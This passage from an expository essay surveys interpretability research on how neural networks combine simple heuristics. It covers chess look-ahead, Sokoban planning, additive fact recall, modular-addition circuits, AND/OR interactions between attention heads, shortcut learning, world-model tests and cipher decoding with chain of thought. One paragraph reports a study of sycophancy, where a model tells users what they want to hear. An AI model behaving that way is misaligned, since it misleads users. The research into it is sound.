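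Jenner and colleagues counted 22 other heads whose attention patterns follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. When they blocked the relevant heads from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. A head that follows knight moves from any square is more general than a neuron tied to A4.

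These results are strong evidence that possible future moves affect Leela's choice. They are much weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. The researchers also selected the puzzles to favour look-ahead, and they can't say how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions or exactly how it works.

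*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined later moves in the line and found effects of the fifth and seventh, though the seventh seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The paper also tested 609 puzzles with two roughly equal options. Disturbing the third move of one option often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it compares the two.

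However, the mechanism varies surprisingly from one kind of puzzle to another. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the first piece moved to, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Other heads matter in other kinds of puzzle. The same patterns seem to activate head 12 whether they occur early or late in the line, as one would expect of a reusable step. Cruz can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two may be hard to separate, since a collection of pattern detectors can carry out a procedure, as in the adder.

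### Right answers that later layers override

A network with a working look-ahead mechanism doesn't always play the move that the mechanism supports. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism still operated in these puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and the same attention weight from the third move's destination to the first move's destination remained important.

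In 87% of these puzzles the correct line involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think that the last layers favour safe play, which usually works in ordinary games. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then found 71.7% of the solutions it had missed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

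The shift also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right before, so it does more than uncover answers that later layers had overridden. It makes the network play more aggressively in general, which tends to work in puzzles. The case for an override is still fairly good, because the look-ahead evidence doesn't depend on the shift, and 63% of the missed solutions were still the top choice just before the final MLP layer.

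### A plan built one square at a time

The clearest case of local rules forming a procedure comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards, without anyone giving it a planning method. For each direction, the network has sets of activations laid out like the board. A high value at a square means a box there will later be pushed in that direction.

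The network's weights extend these paths one step at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path, erase its last few steps and let another route develop. Each update applies a local rule about neighbouring squares. Repeated across the board, these updates behave like a planner that searches from both boxes and targets and backtracks when it reaches a dead end.

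The network can use this method because it is convolutional and recurrent. Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every location, so a rule learned in one corner works in the others. Recurrence lets the network feed an unfinished plan back into the same layers and improve it. Othello-GPT has neither feature. It treats squares as separate tokens, nothing in its architecture makes their rules alike, and it can't feed a finished board back into earlier layers. The shared weights also make the generating program easy to see, since the same path-extending rules could run on a board of any size. The whole network might still fail on larger puzzles, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse engineering as partial.

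## How rules combine into one answer

Every component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the contributions to each logit add up. Adding is the correct way to combine rules that draw on independent evidence. But rules often overlap or depend on one another, so the sum can be overconfident, and the effect of removing one rule can depend heavily on which others remain.

### Adding log-odds

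Suppose a model has two cues, A and B, about whether a statement $y$ is true. Write $O(y)$ for the *prior odds*, the odds on $y$ before either cue. Bayes' rule gives the odds after both:

$$O(y \mid A,B) = O(y)\,\frac{P(A,B \mid y)}{P(A,B \mid \neg y)}$$

Now assume that the cues are independent given the answer. For someone who already knows whether $y$ is true, in other words, A carries no information about B. The fraction then splits into one factor per cue:

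$$O(y \mid A,B) = O(y)\,\frac{P(A \mid y)}{P(A \mid \neg y)}\,\frac{P(B \mid y)}{P(B \mid \neg y)}$$

By Bayes' rule for A alone, the factor for A equals $O(y \mid A)/O(y)$, and the same goes for B. Substituting these and taking logarithms gives

$$\operatorname{logit} P(y \mid A,B) = \operatorname{logit} P(y \mid A) + \operatorname{logit} P(y \mid B) - \operatorname{logit} P(y)$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. (If only two tokens are possible, the difference between the model's logits for them is the log-odds.) The last term is there because both predictions already include the prior, so adding them counts it twice. It vanishes only when the prior odds are even.

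Starting from even odds, three independent rules that each give odds of 2:1 together give 8:1, or 89%. If the three rules are copies of one another, the correct odds are still 2:1, or 67%, so 8:1 is overconfident. Training can correct for this because it penalises confident mistakes. It could shrink each copy's log-odds contribution to a third, which would bring the total back to 2:1. A rule's contribution in a trained model may therefore differ from what the rule would justify on its own.

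When the prior odds are uneven, the last term can make a large difference. Suppose every whole number from 0 to 999 is equally likely to be the answer to 226 - 68, so the prior odds on 158 are 1:999. Learning only that the answer lies between 150 and 180 makes them 1:30, and learning only that it ends in 8 makes them 1:99. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules, so the true odds given both are 1:2. Adding the two log-odds without the last term gives 1:2,970, while including it gives about 1:3. The remaining difference arises because the rules are not quite independent.

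If each of two neurons adds a fixed amount to the logit of every number that fits its own rule, then 158, 168 and 178, which fit both rules, get both increases. Softmax then computes their probabilities relative to all the other numbers, so the language model doesn't need a separate correction.

### Facts as sums

Language models seem to use this kind of addition when they recall facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to the words "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, without favouring Italy. Some heads do both, and the MLP layers also raise the logits of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest total because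 all of these components raise its logit.

The heads' contributions are independent enough that some promote wrong answers. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head that attends to the subject still raises the score of "basketball", even though the answer should be a country. Patching the top few heads that attend to the relation did not reduce performance on average, so their output apparently doesn't depend on the subject of the prompt. However, the dataset was small and handwritten, and Chughtai and colleagues counted the model as correct if the answer was among its ten most likely tokens.

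They call this pattern the *additive motif*, and two identical components don't qualify. They illustrate it with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One rule adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 6, −0.5 for 4 and −1.5 for 5. It is positive only when both rules apply, so its sign is right for every whole number, although neither rule tests for divisibility by 6. Read as log-odds, 0.5 is a weak prediction (a probability of 62%), but multiplying the rules' outputs and the constant by ten raises the probability for 6 to more than 99%.

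### What a removal costs

There are two simple pictures of how a model with several subprocesses gets its answers. In one, each input has its own circuit, and removing a circuit costs accuracy on the inputs it handled. In the other, all the subprocesses contribute to every input, and removing one multiplies the error. Suppose there are three, and in the shared case each gives odds of about 100:1 on the right answer:

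| Removed | One circuit per input: inputs left without a circuit | Shared: chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One | A third | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | Two thirds | 1 in 100 |
| All three | All | 1 in 2 |

In the shared case, removing one subprocess makes errors a hundred times as common but lowers accuracy only from 99.9999% to 99.99%. Anyone who used accuracy to search for the circuit would probably discard that subprocess. Each removal lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount, 4.6.

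The figures for the shared case hold only when all the subprocesses support the right answer. If each one independently supports the wrong answer on 1% of inputs, two of them disagree on about 2% of inputs, and their sum is then a tie. The overall error is about 1% with two subprocesses, the same as with one, and about 0.03% with three. The multiplying picture fits best when every subprocess supports the right answer on every input and they differ only in which wrong answers they fail to rule out.

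The ablations that Nikankin and colleagues performed on arithmetic neurons are harder to interpret if many rules contribute to each answer. Removing every neuron with a given label left about two thirds of the matching prompts correct. The prompts that failed may be those where the correct answer already had the smallest margin, in which case the loss of accuracy is a poor measure of how much the rule contributed to the other prompts.

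### Five waves in one network

A small network trained on modular addition is the clearest case of subprocesses working in parallel. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and, after long training, got nearly all of the others right.

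The network adds angles, as in the Clock procedure described earlier for language models. It uses five *key frequencies*, and at frequency $k$ each step of 1 turns the angle by $k/113$ of a full circle. The logit for a candidate answer $c$ is approximately

$$\text{Logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

with one fitted weight $\alpha_k$ per frequency. This formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

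Every wave peaks at the right answer, but each also comes close to its peak at some wrong ones. For 50 + 80, giving all five waves equal weight, the values are:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
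| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates 17 from 9 or 1. Frequency 35 separates 17 from 9 but hardly affects the score of 1, which frequency 52 lowers. Nanda and colleagues give this as the reason the network adds several waves. Any two of the waves have a correlation of exactly zero over all 113 candidates. This doesn't guarantee that they are independent, but it does mean they are far from being copies of one another.

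The frequencies are also largely separate inside the network, where 433 of the 512 neurons each closely follow a function of a single frequency. Those that share a frequency affect the logits only at that frequency. The attention heads separate the frequencies less, since two of the four strengthen all five.

The network's average loss is $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a total probability of about 1 in 4 million for all the wrong answers. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing a key frequency multiplies the odds of each wrong answer by a factor that depends on the answer. For example, dropping frequency 35 would multiply the odds of 9 against 17 by $e^{1.99\alpha_{35}}$, but the odds of 1 against 17 by only $e^{0.04\alpha_{35}}$.

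The number of waves a network uses depends partly on chance during training. Four more runs from different random starting points used three or four key frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between runs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention use far more frequencies, half the modulus rounded down, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113.

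### AND, OR and addition

In the modular-addition network, the last step is a sum. Elsewhere, components often feed a later component that does something other than add. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three relations, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates, and illustrate them with a toy circuit in which two attention heads feed one unit. In the table, $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each head outputs 1, except in the additive case, where one outputs 1.5.

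| Relation | Unit's output | Both heads present | One removed | Both removed | Sum of the separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ablating a single head is misleading when heads combine by AND or OR, because each head seems responsible for the whole output under AND and seems to do nothing under OR.

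If the experimenter patches in the opposite direction, starting from the contrasting prompt and restoring one head's original activation, the output returns when the two heads form an OR but doesn't change when they form an AND. Most automated searches only remove components, so they fail to find both heads of an OR. ACDC discards whichever head it tests first, which makes the other necessary, so it keeps that one. Edge attribution patching estimates each effect with everything else intact, so it finds neither head.

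Chen and colleagues therefore search for edges both by removing them and by restoring them. They label an edge AND if they find it only by removal, OR if they find it only by restoration, and additive if they find it both ways. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, AND gates mostly join heads with different functions, such as the S-inhibition and induction heads that feed a name mover. OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The final output adds up the three name movers, and additive gates contribute more to the output than the other two types.

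But this doesn't establish how much of a circuit is additive, because the proportion varies with the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three types of edge, while a search that learns which edges to keep found mostly additive ones. The labels also depend on the two searches being compared keeping about the same number of edges. If one keeps more, the additive edges that only it keeps look like AND or OR edges.

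The choice of measure can also make additive contributions look as if they interact. Chen and colleagues measure damage by KL divergence, a distance between the model's output probabilities before and after the change. For small changes it grows with the square of the change in the logits, so removing two equal, purely additive contributions does about four times as much damage as removing one, and the pair can look like a mild OR. Probabilities have the same problem. Removing the three 2:1 rules one after another lowers the probability from 89% to 80%, 67% and 50%. These steps get larger, although they are equal in log-odds.

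### Finding the missing partner

To measure how far two components are from adding, one can subtract the separate losses from the joint loss:

$$I_{12} = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

This *interaction* is 0 for addition, −1 for the toy AND and +1 for the toy OR. Larger sets also have terms for triples, quadruples and so on. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and more than $10^{43}$ sets, so nobody can measure every set.

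Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a way to look for backups with less computation. They prove that a completely inactive backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. Their method therefore removes a known set of heads first, then measures how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining head. The increase reflects the head's interactions of every order with the removed set, so researchers don't have to list them.

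Gong and colleagues tested the method on the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing these together with their eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The method ranked a backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads, which must already be known. On other mechanisms, the scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but only weakly, with an average rank agreement of 0.12.

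Other recent work also finds heads that matter mainly in combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analysed ten heads on the same task and found the strongest cooperation between induction and S-inhibition heads. Chen and colleagues would presumably call this an AND. Three heads, two of them name movers, showed almost no effect when patched alone but contributed in pairs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads using only the weights, and its groups contain redundant induction heads that single-head tests miss. This grouping could help find likely partners before ablating anything.

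### Rules that feed or cancel other rules

Different mechanisms can produce an interaction of the same sign. Suppose rule B only passes on the output of rule A. Removing either rule breaks the same path, and removing both does no further damage, so the measured effects are the same as for an AND, where two separate inputs are both necessary. Distinguishing a chain from an AND requires tracing the paths between components, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers.

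*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating six important heads together had only 17 to 24% of the summed effect of ablating each one separately. The paper's explanation is that the heads compensate for one another. But ordinary backup heads should make the joint damage exceed the sum, as they do in GPT-2 small. A chain of heads, or several heads that are all necessary, would fit the result better, though the damage could also have reached a ceiling.

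Cancellation is equally easy to misread. Suppose rule A adds 3 to the right logit and a later component subtracts a third of whatever A adds, leaving a total of 2. Removing A lowers the logit by 2 instead of 3, because the subtraction disappears too. Removing the later component raises it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is 2 − 2 + 1 = +1, as for the toy OR, even though neither component can replace the other. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a head in GPT-2 whose removal improved accuracy by 12 percentage points on selected inputs. It also points out that a head can seem redundant only because another head is suppressing it.

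In the same review, ablating early heads makes the later heads that depend on them fail, while ablating late heads has more local effects. Adding up direct contributions to the logits therefore underestimates the influence of early rules. In Nikankin and colleagues' totals of support for the right token, for example, a neuron that activated ten later neurons was credited only with its own direct contribution.

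## What the word "heuristic" leaves open about generalisation

A model that relies on a bag of heuristics may fail on new inputs, but the presence of heuristics doesn't imply that it will. People often infer that it will because the model learned its rules from the training data and each rule covers a narrow pattern, so they expect nothing in the model to produce the right answer when an input looks different. But every condition in the parallel adder is also narrow, and the adder is right on every input of its size.

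Whether a model fails depends on what its rules are and on what is new about the input. "Will it generalise?" is really four questions:

- Is each rule still correct on the new data?
- Do the rules cover the new case?
- Do they combine correctly in combinations that did not occur in training?
- Do they extend to larger inputs?

The answers can differ even for a single rule of addition, such as "the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum".

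### The last-digit rule

For positive whole numbers the rule is a mathematical fact, so it holds for every new sum. Numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, whether the sum is 36 + 59 or 4,786 + 3,659. The rule fails when one number is negative, since −36 + 59 is 23, and training only on positive numbers would not teach a model this exception. A model can also apply a true rule unreliably, because the neurons that implement it might not activate when the same sum appears in an unfamiliar format.

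A small training set can cover nearly all of the rule's 100 cases, one for each pair of last digits. Suppose a network trains on 500 random sums out of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. About 95% of the sums are then new to it, but on average it has missed fewer than one of the 100 pairs. If it memorised the last digit of the answer for each pair it saw, it would get the last digit right on nearly all the new sums. It would still need other rules for the rest of the answer.

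Combining the rules is a separate problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5, which works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true total. An estimate of 88 would lead to 85, which has the right last digit but is off by 10. Studying the last-digit rule alone would not reveal how often this happens. Training adjusts the strengths of rules to suit the combinations that occur in the data, so rules that rarely apply together may be badly balanced when they do.

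The last-digit rule still holds for longer numbers, but the model also needs the other digits, and an estimate trained on totals below 200 won't supply them. The tokeniser may also split a long number into pieces, leaving the last digit in a token that the model's version of the rule doesn't use.

### Between a stored answer and a procedure

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say that a model has "principled understanding" when it no longer relies on a collection of memorised facts but on a circuit that connects them. Their main example is a network that adds numbers modulo 113. In large language models, they more often see many mechanisms working in parallel, each simple, context-specific and "individually insufficient for generalization". A rule that can't determine an answer alone may still do so together with others, so "individually"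 is an important qualification.

For 36 + 59, and for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the steps from memorisation to a full procedure look like this:

| What the model has | Example | Sums it applies to | Totals it leaves possible | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 36 + 59 = 95 | 1 | 1 | No use |
| Range rule | The total is from 90 to 99 | 955 | 10 | No use for totals outside the range |
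| Remainder rule | Last digits 6 and 9 give 5 | 100 | 19 | Still true |
| Full procedure | Add each column and carry | 10,000 | 1 | Still true, if the model can carry out all the steps |

The rows are ordered by how far each item extends beyond familiar numbers, though other orders are possible. The range rule applies to almost ten times as many of these sums as the remainder rule, but it is useless for a total of 8,445. A complete set of 100 remainder rules would determine the last digit of every sum, and the model could have memorised all 100. A model can therefore memorise the parts and generalise by combining them, so it is misleading to ask whether it memorises *or* generalises.

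A model can also fail to generalise when it contains the full procedure. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms that found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to content can override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations". In such cases the correct rule is present and covers the input, but the model fails because of how it combines that rule with the other mechanisms.

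### Shortcuts in judging what follows

The inference from heuristics to failure has a respectable history. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models used three shortcuts, because the standard training set, MNLI, contained so few examples against them:

| The second sentence follows if it is... | Example where this is wrong | Training examples for | Training examples against |
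|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical part of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The word-overlap shortcut gives the right label in 89% of the training examples it applies to. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle those by learning a second shortcut based on the word "not".

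McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, half of which fit the shortcuts and half of which broke them. They tested four models, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time, which scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. All four models were nearly always right on the pairs that fit the shortcuts, but mostly scored below 10% on the pairs that broke them, where chance was 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowd workers also found the sentences fairly hard and scored 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves.

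The models' rules were clearly mostly correct in training and wrong on the new data, but the models may have been capable of better. BERT did well on other tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the relevant information, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that information. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the difficult kinds to the training data, an increase of about 8%, the same architectures did very well, apart from the one that ignores word order.

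They also checked whether the models had merely learned the new templates, by leaving some types of sentence out of the added data. BERT handled some of the missing types, such as sentences that open with adverbs like "certainly" or "probably". But when the added passive examples included only cases where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, BERT scored 0% on passives where it does, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

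### Orbits and boards

A shortcut test changes the inputs to a task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead gave models a new task on the same inputs. They argue that if a model has found the law behind its training data, it should use that law when it learns a related task from a few examples.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a new dataset) to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

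Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the predicted forces. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the program returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance at all. Four other samples gave four other strange formulas, while a comparison model that received the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. However, such a program will return some formula for almost any set of numbers. The results are good evidence that the predictions aren't Newtonian, and weaker evidence that the model contains anything like five separate laws.

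Their test on Othello is more general. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few labelled games, and looked at its predictions $\hat m(x)$ for other games $x$. Different games can lead to the same board, $\phi(x)$. A model that builds on the board should give the same label to games that share one, and should often give different labels to games that don't. The two scores start from the quantities

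$$P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m(x) \neq \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same architecture without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game therefore didn't help the model to treat identical boards alike, and it made it more likely to confuse different ones.

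Models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, giving them the same label. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had discs of the wrong colour but exactly the right set of legal moves.

This is compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves. A model's later layers may use a representation even when fine-tuning on a new task builds on something else that is easier to use. In terms of the four questions, the rules are correct and cover every ordinary prediction of a move, but not a task that depends on differences between boards that never mattered for the next move.

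Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to choices in the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the trained model's token vectors that tracks position, and the best one reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Such inaccurate positions make it hard for the model to learn a law that depends on distance.

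They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the training contexts, which keeps small prediction errors from growing. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When they also let it see only the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. The reason is that over a short time $\Delta t$, a planet's position $\mathbf r$ follows

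$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\mathbf r(t) - \mathbf r(t-\Delta t) + \mathbf a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees two positions has to work out $\mathbf a$. A model that sees a long stretch of the orbit can continue the ellipse and never needs it.

Kepler's ellipses hold for every new planet that orbits a single sun, so a model that fits them will pass any test on new orbits of that kind, but fitting them doesn't prepare it for questions about force. Liu and colleagues used a simpler dataset than Vafa and colleagues, with one planet at a time and a sun of constant mass, and they knew in advance that a short memory suits Newton's laws. Their result doesn't prove that the same changes would repair the original model, but it makes it hard to blame the failure on the transformer architecture itself.

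### Competing rules during training

The answer to the question about combination can change as a model trains. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the same models on prompts with a misleading pattern. In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose correct answers run in order from 1 to 32, followed by a question such as 68 − 62. A model that continues the pattern answers 33, and one that subtracts answers 6. The score depends on which answer the model gives the higher probability.

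OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematical word problems, was stable throughout training. A single further training step hardly changed the results. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

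A natural explanation is that the model had rules for subtracting and rules for continuing a pattern all along, and the balance between them shifted. It seems unlikely that it forgot how to subtract and learned it again within 40 billion tokens. The shift needn't be large. If the right answer has a probability of 82% against its rival, lowering its log-odds by 3 leaves it with 18%. Every prompt in the test contains the same kind of pattern that the model could wrongly continue, so many answers could flip together.

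Wen and colleagues similarly propose that general circuits compete with shallower ones for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which win. In an earlier version, they described the model as switching between "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". The later abstract leaves this out, which is sensible because their evidence is about behaviour and they did not look for the circuits.

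The swings also differ between datasets. In another test, the examples in the prompt are film reviews with their labels swapped, and the model has to follow these examples instead of the patterns it learned in training. Checkpoints that do this well on short reviews don't reliably do so on long ones (the correlation is 0.43). Larger models avoid falling back on the learned patterns more often, but they show the same swings on harder tasks.

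The differences can persist through later training. Wen and colleagues gave the same extra mathematics training to a checkpoint that had done well across their tests and a later one that had done badly. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. An analysis of the heuristics in a single checkpoint may therefore describe a balance that was different a few days earlier.

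### Frequent ciphers and easy ciphers

Familiar inputs are often easy ones too, which makes it difficult to tell whether a model succeeds by memory or by procedure. Shift ciphers help to separate the two. In these codes, every letter moves forward by a fixed number of places, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. To decode a shift of $n$, one can go back $n$ places or forward $26 - n$, so the smallest number of steps is

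$$\min(n,\ 26-n)$$

A shift of 13 needs the most steps and is also by far the most common one on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A model that relies on memory should do best at 13, while one that counts through the alphabet and sometimes miscounts should do worst there.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on all 25 shifts. The answers were seven-letter strings, ranging from common words to nonsense. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it had to answer immediately, but its average score rose to 32% when the prompt told it to write down the letters one at a time, a method known as *chain of thought*.

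Both predictions were correct. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered as it approached 25, with a spike at 13. Accuracy was also higher when the answer was more likely. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 of 100 common words but only 26 of the 100 least likely strings.

Prabhakar and colleagues call this a mixture of memorisation and "noisy reasoning", in which GPT-4 carries out a real procedure but may go wrong at each step. Their best evidence is the high accuracy at a shift of 25. Ciphers with that shift are rare in ordinary text, so memorisation should help little, but decoding them only requires moving each letter one step forward.

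GPT-4 may instead have learned only rules for short jumps in the alphabet, with a limited ability to combine them. Neighbouring letters occur together whenever anyone writes out the alphabet, so the letter pairs needed for a shift of 25 are very familiar even though the cipher isn't. Accuracy would then fall with distance because the pairs become less familiar or because the model has to combine more rules.

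The mistakes don't show whether GPT-4 follows a procedure or relies on memorised letter pairs. For shifts of 20 to 23, its wrong letters are often the right distance away but in the wrong direction. With a shift of 20, it should go forward 6 places but sometimes goes back 6. This suggests that it works out distance and direction separately, as a procedure would. But a model that had memorised which letters are six places apart, but not reliably which comes first, would make the same mistake.

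The two readings are closer than they sound, since a model that applies "move one letter" six times is following a procedure made of heuristics. They differ on whether the model can keep reusing the rule, which Prabhakar and colleagues don't settle because they studied only the model's outputs. Their results do show that, on this task, GPT-4 isn't merely recalling ciphers it has seen.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could follow the general procedure well enough. Its weakness was in the individual operations on letters. This is a limit on the rules it had available, and gives little evidence about whether it can apply rules in sequence.

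### Writing the steps down

A language model produces one token per pass through its layers, adds it to the text, and reads the longer text on the next pass. When the model writes down a result from a late layer, that result can enter the next pass at the first layer, which avoids the obstacle that Othello-GPT faces with its finished boards. A 32-layer model that writes ten tokens can run a computation through up to 320 layers in sequence instead of 32.

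This lets a small set of rules do a great deal of work. To add 4,786 and 3,659, a model could write:

| Column | Digits and carry | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 + 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 + 5 + 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 6 + 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 3 + 1 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 8,445. Each row uses one of 200 addition facts, which cover the 100 pairs of digits with and without a carry. A model could have memorised all 200, and numbers of any length require no further facts. The model also needs rules for copying the carry, finding the next column and stopping at the end, and these rules may well be what fails on very long numbers.

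Small errors also accumulate over many steps. If each step is right with probability $p$ and mistakes are independent, the probability that all $n$ steps are right is $p^n$. At 99% per step, this is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. GPT-4's 32% on seven-letter strings would correspond to about 85% per letter. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better than this formula, so heuristics for checking may matter as much as those for calculating.

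Does the text itself matter, or only the extra passes? Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work through the cipher as before but to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. Its accuracy dropped to roughly what it had been without any steps. GPT-4 evidently needed the letters on the page. (They note that other researchers have trained models to make use of meaningless filler tokens, so this is not true of every model.)

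The written steps still don't fully determine the final answer. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter but gave the right final answer for 34 of 100 common words, presumably because it recognised the word that the letters nearly spelled. For unlikely strings this happened once, while in 14 cases GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly and then gave a different answer. The rules that favour familiar words compete with the rule that copies the letters, which helps when the right answer is a common word and hurts when it is an unlikely string.

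### What follows for mathematics

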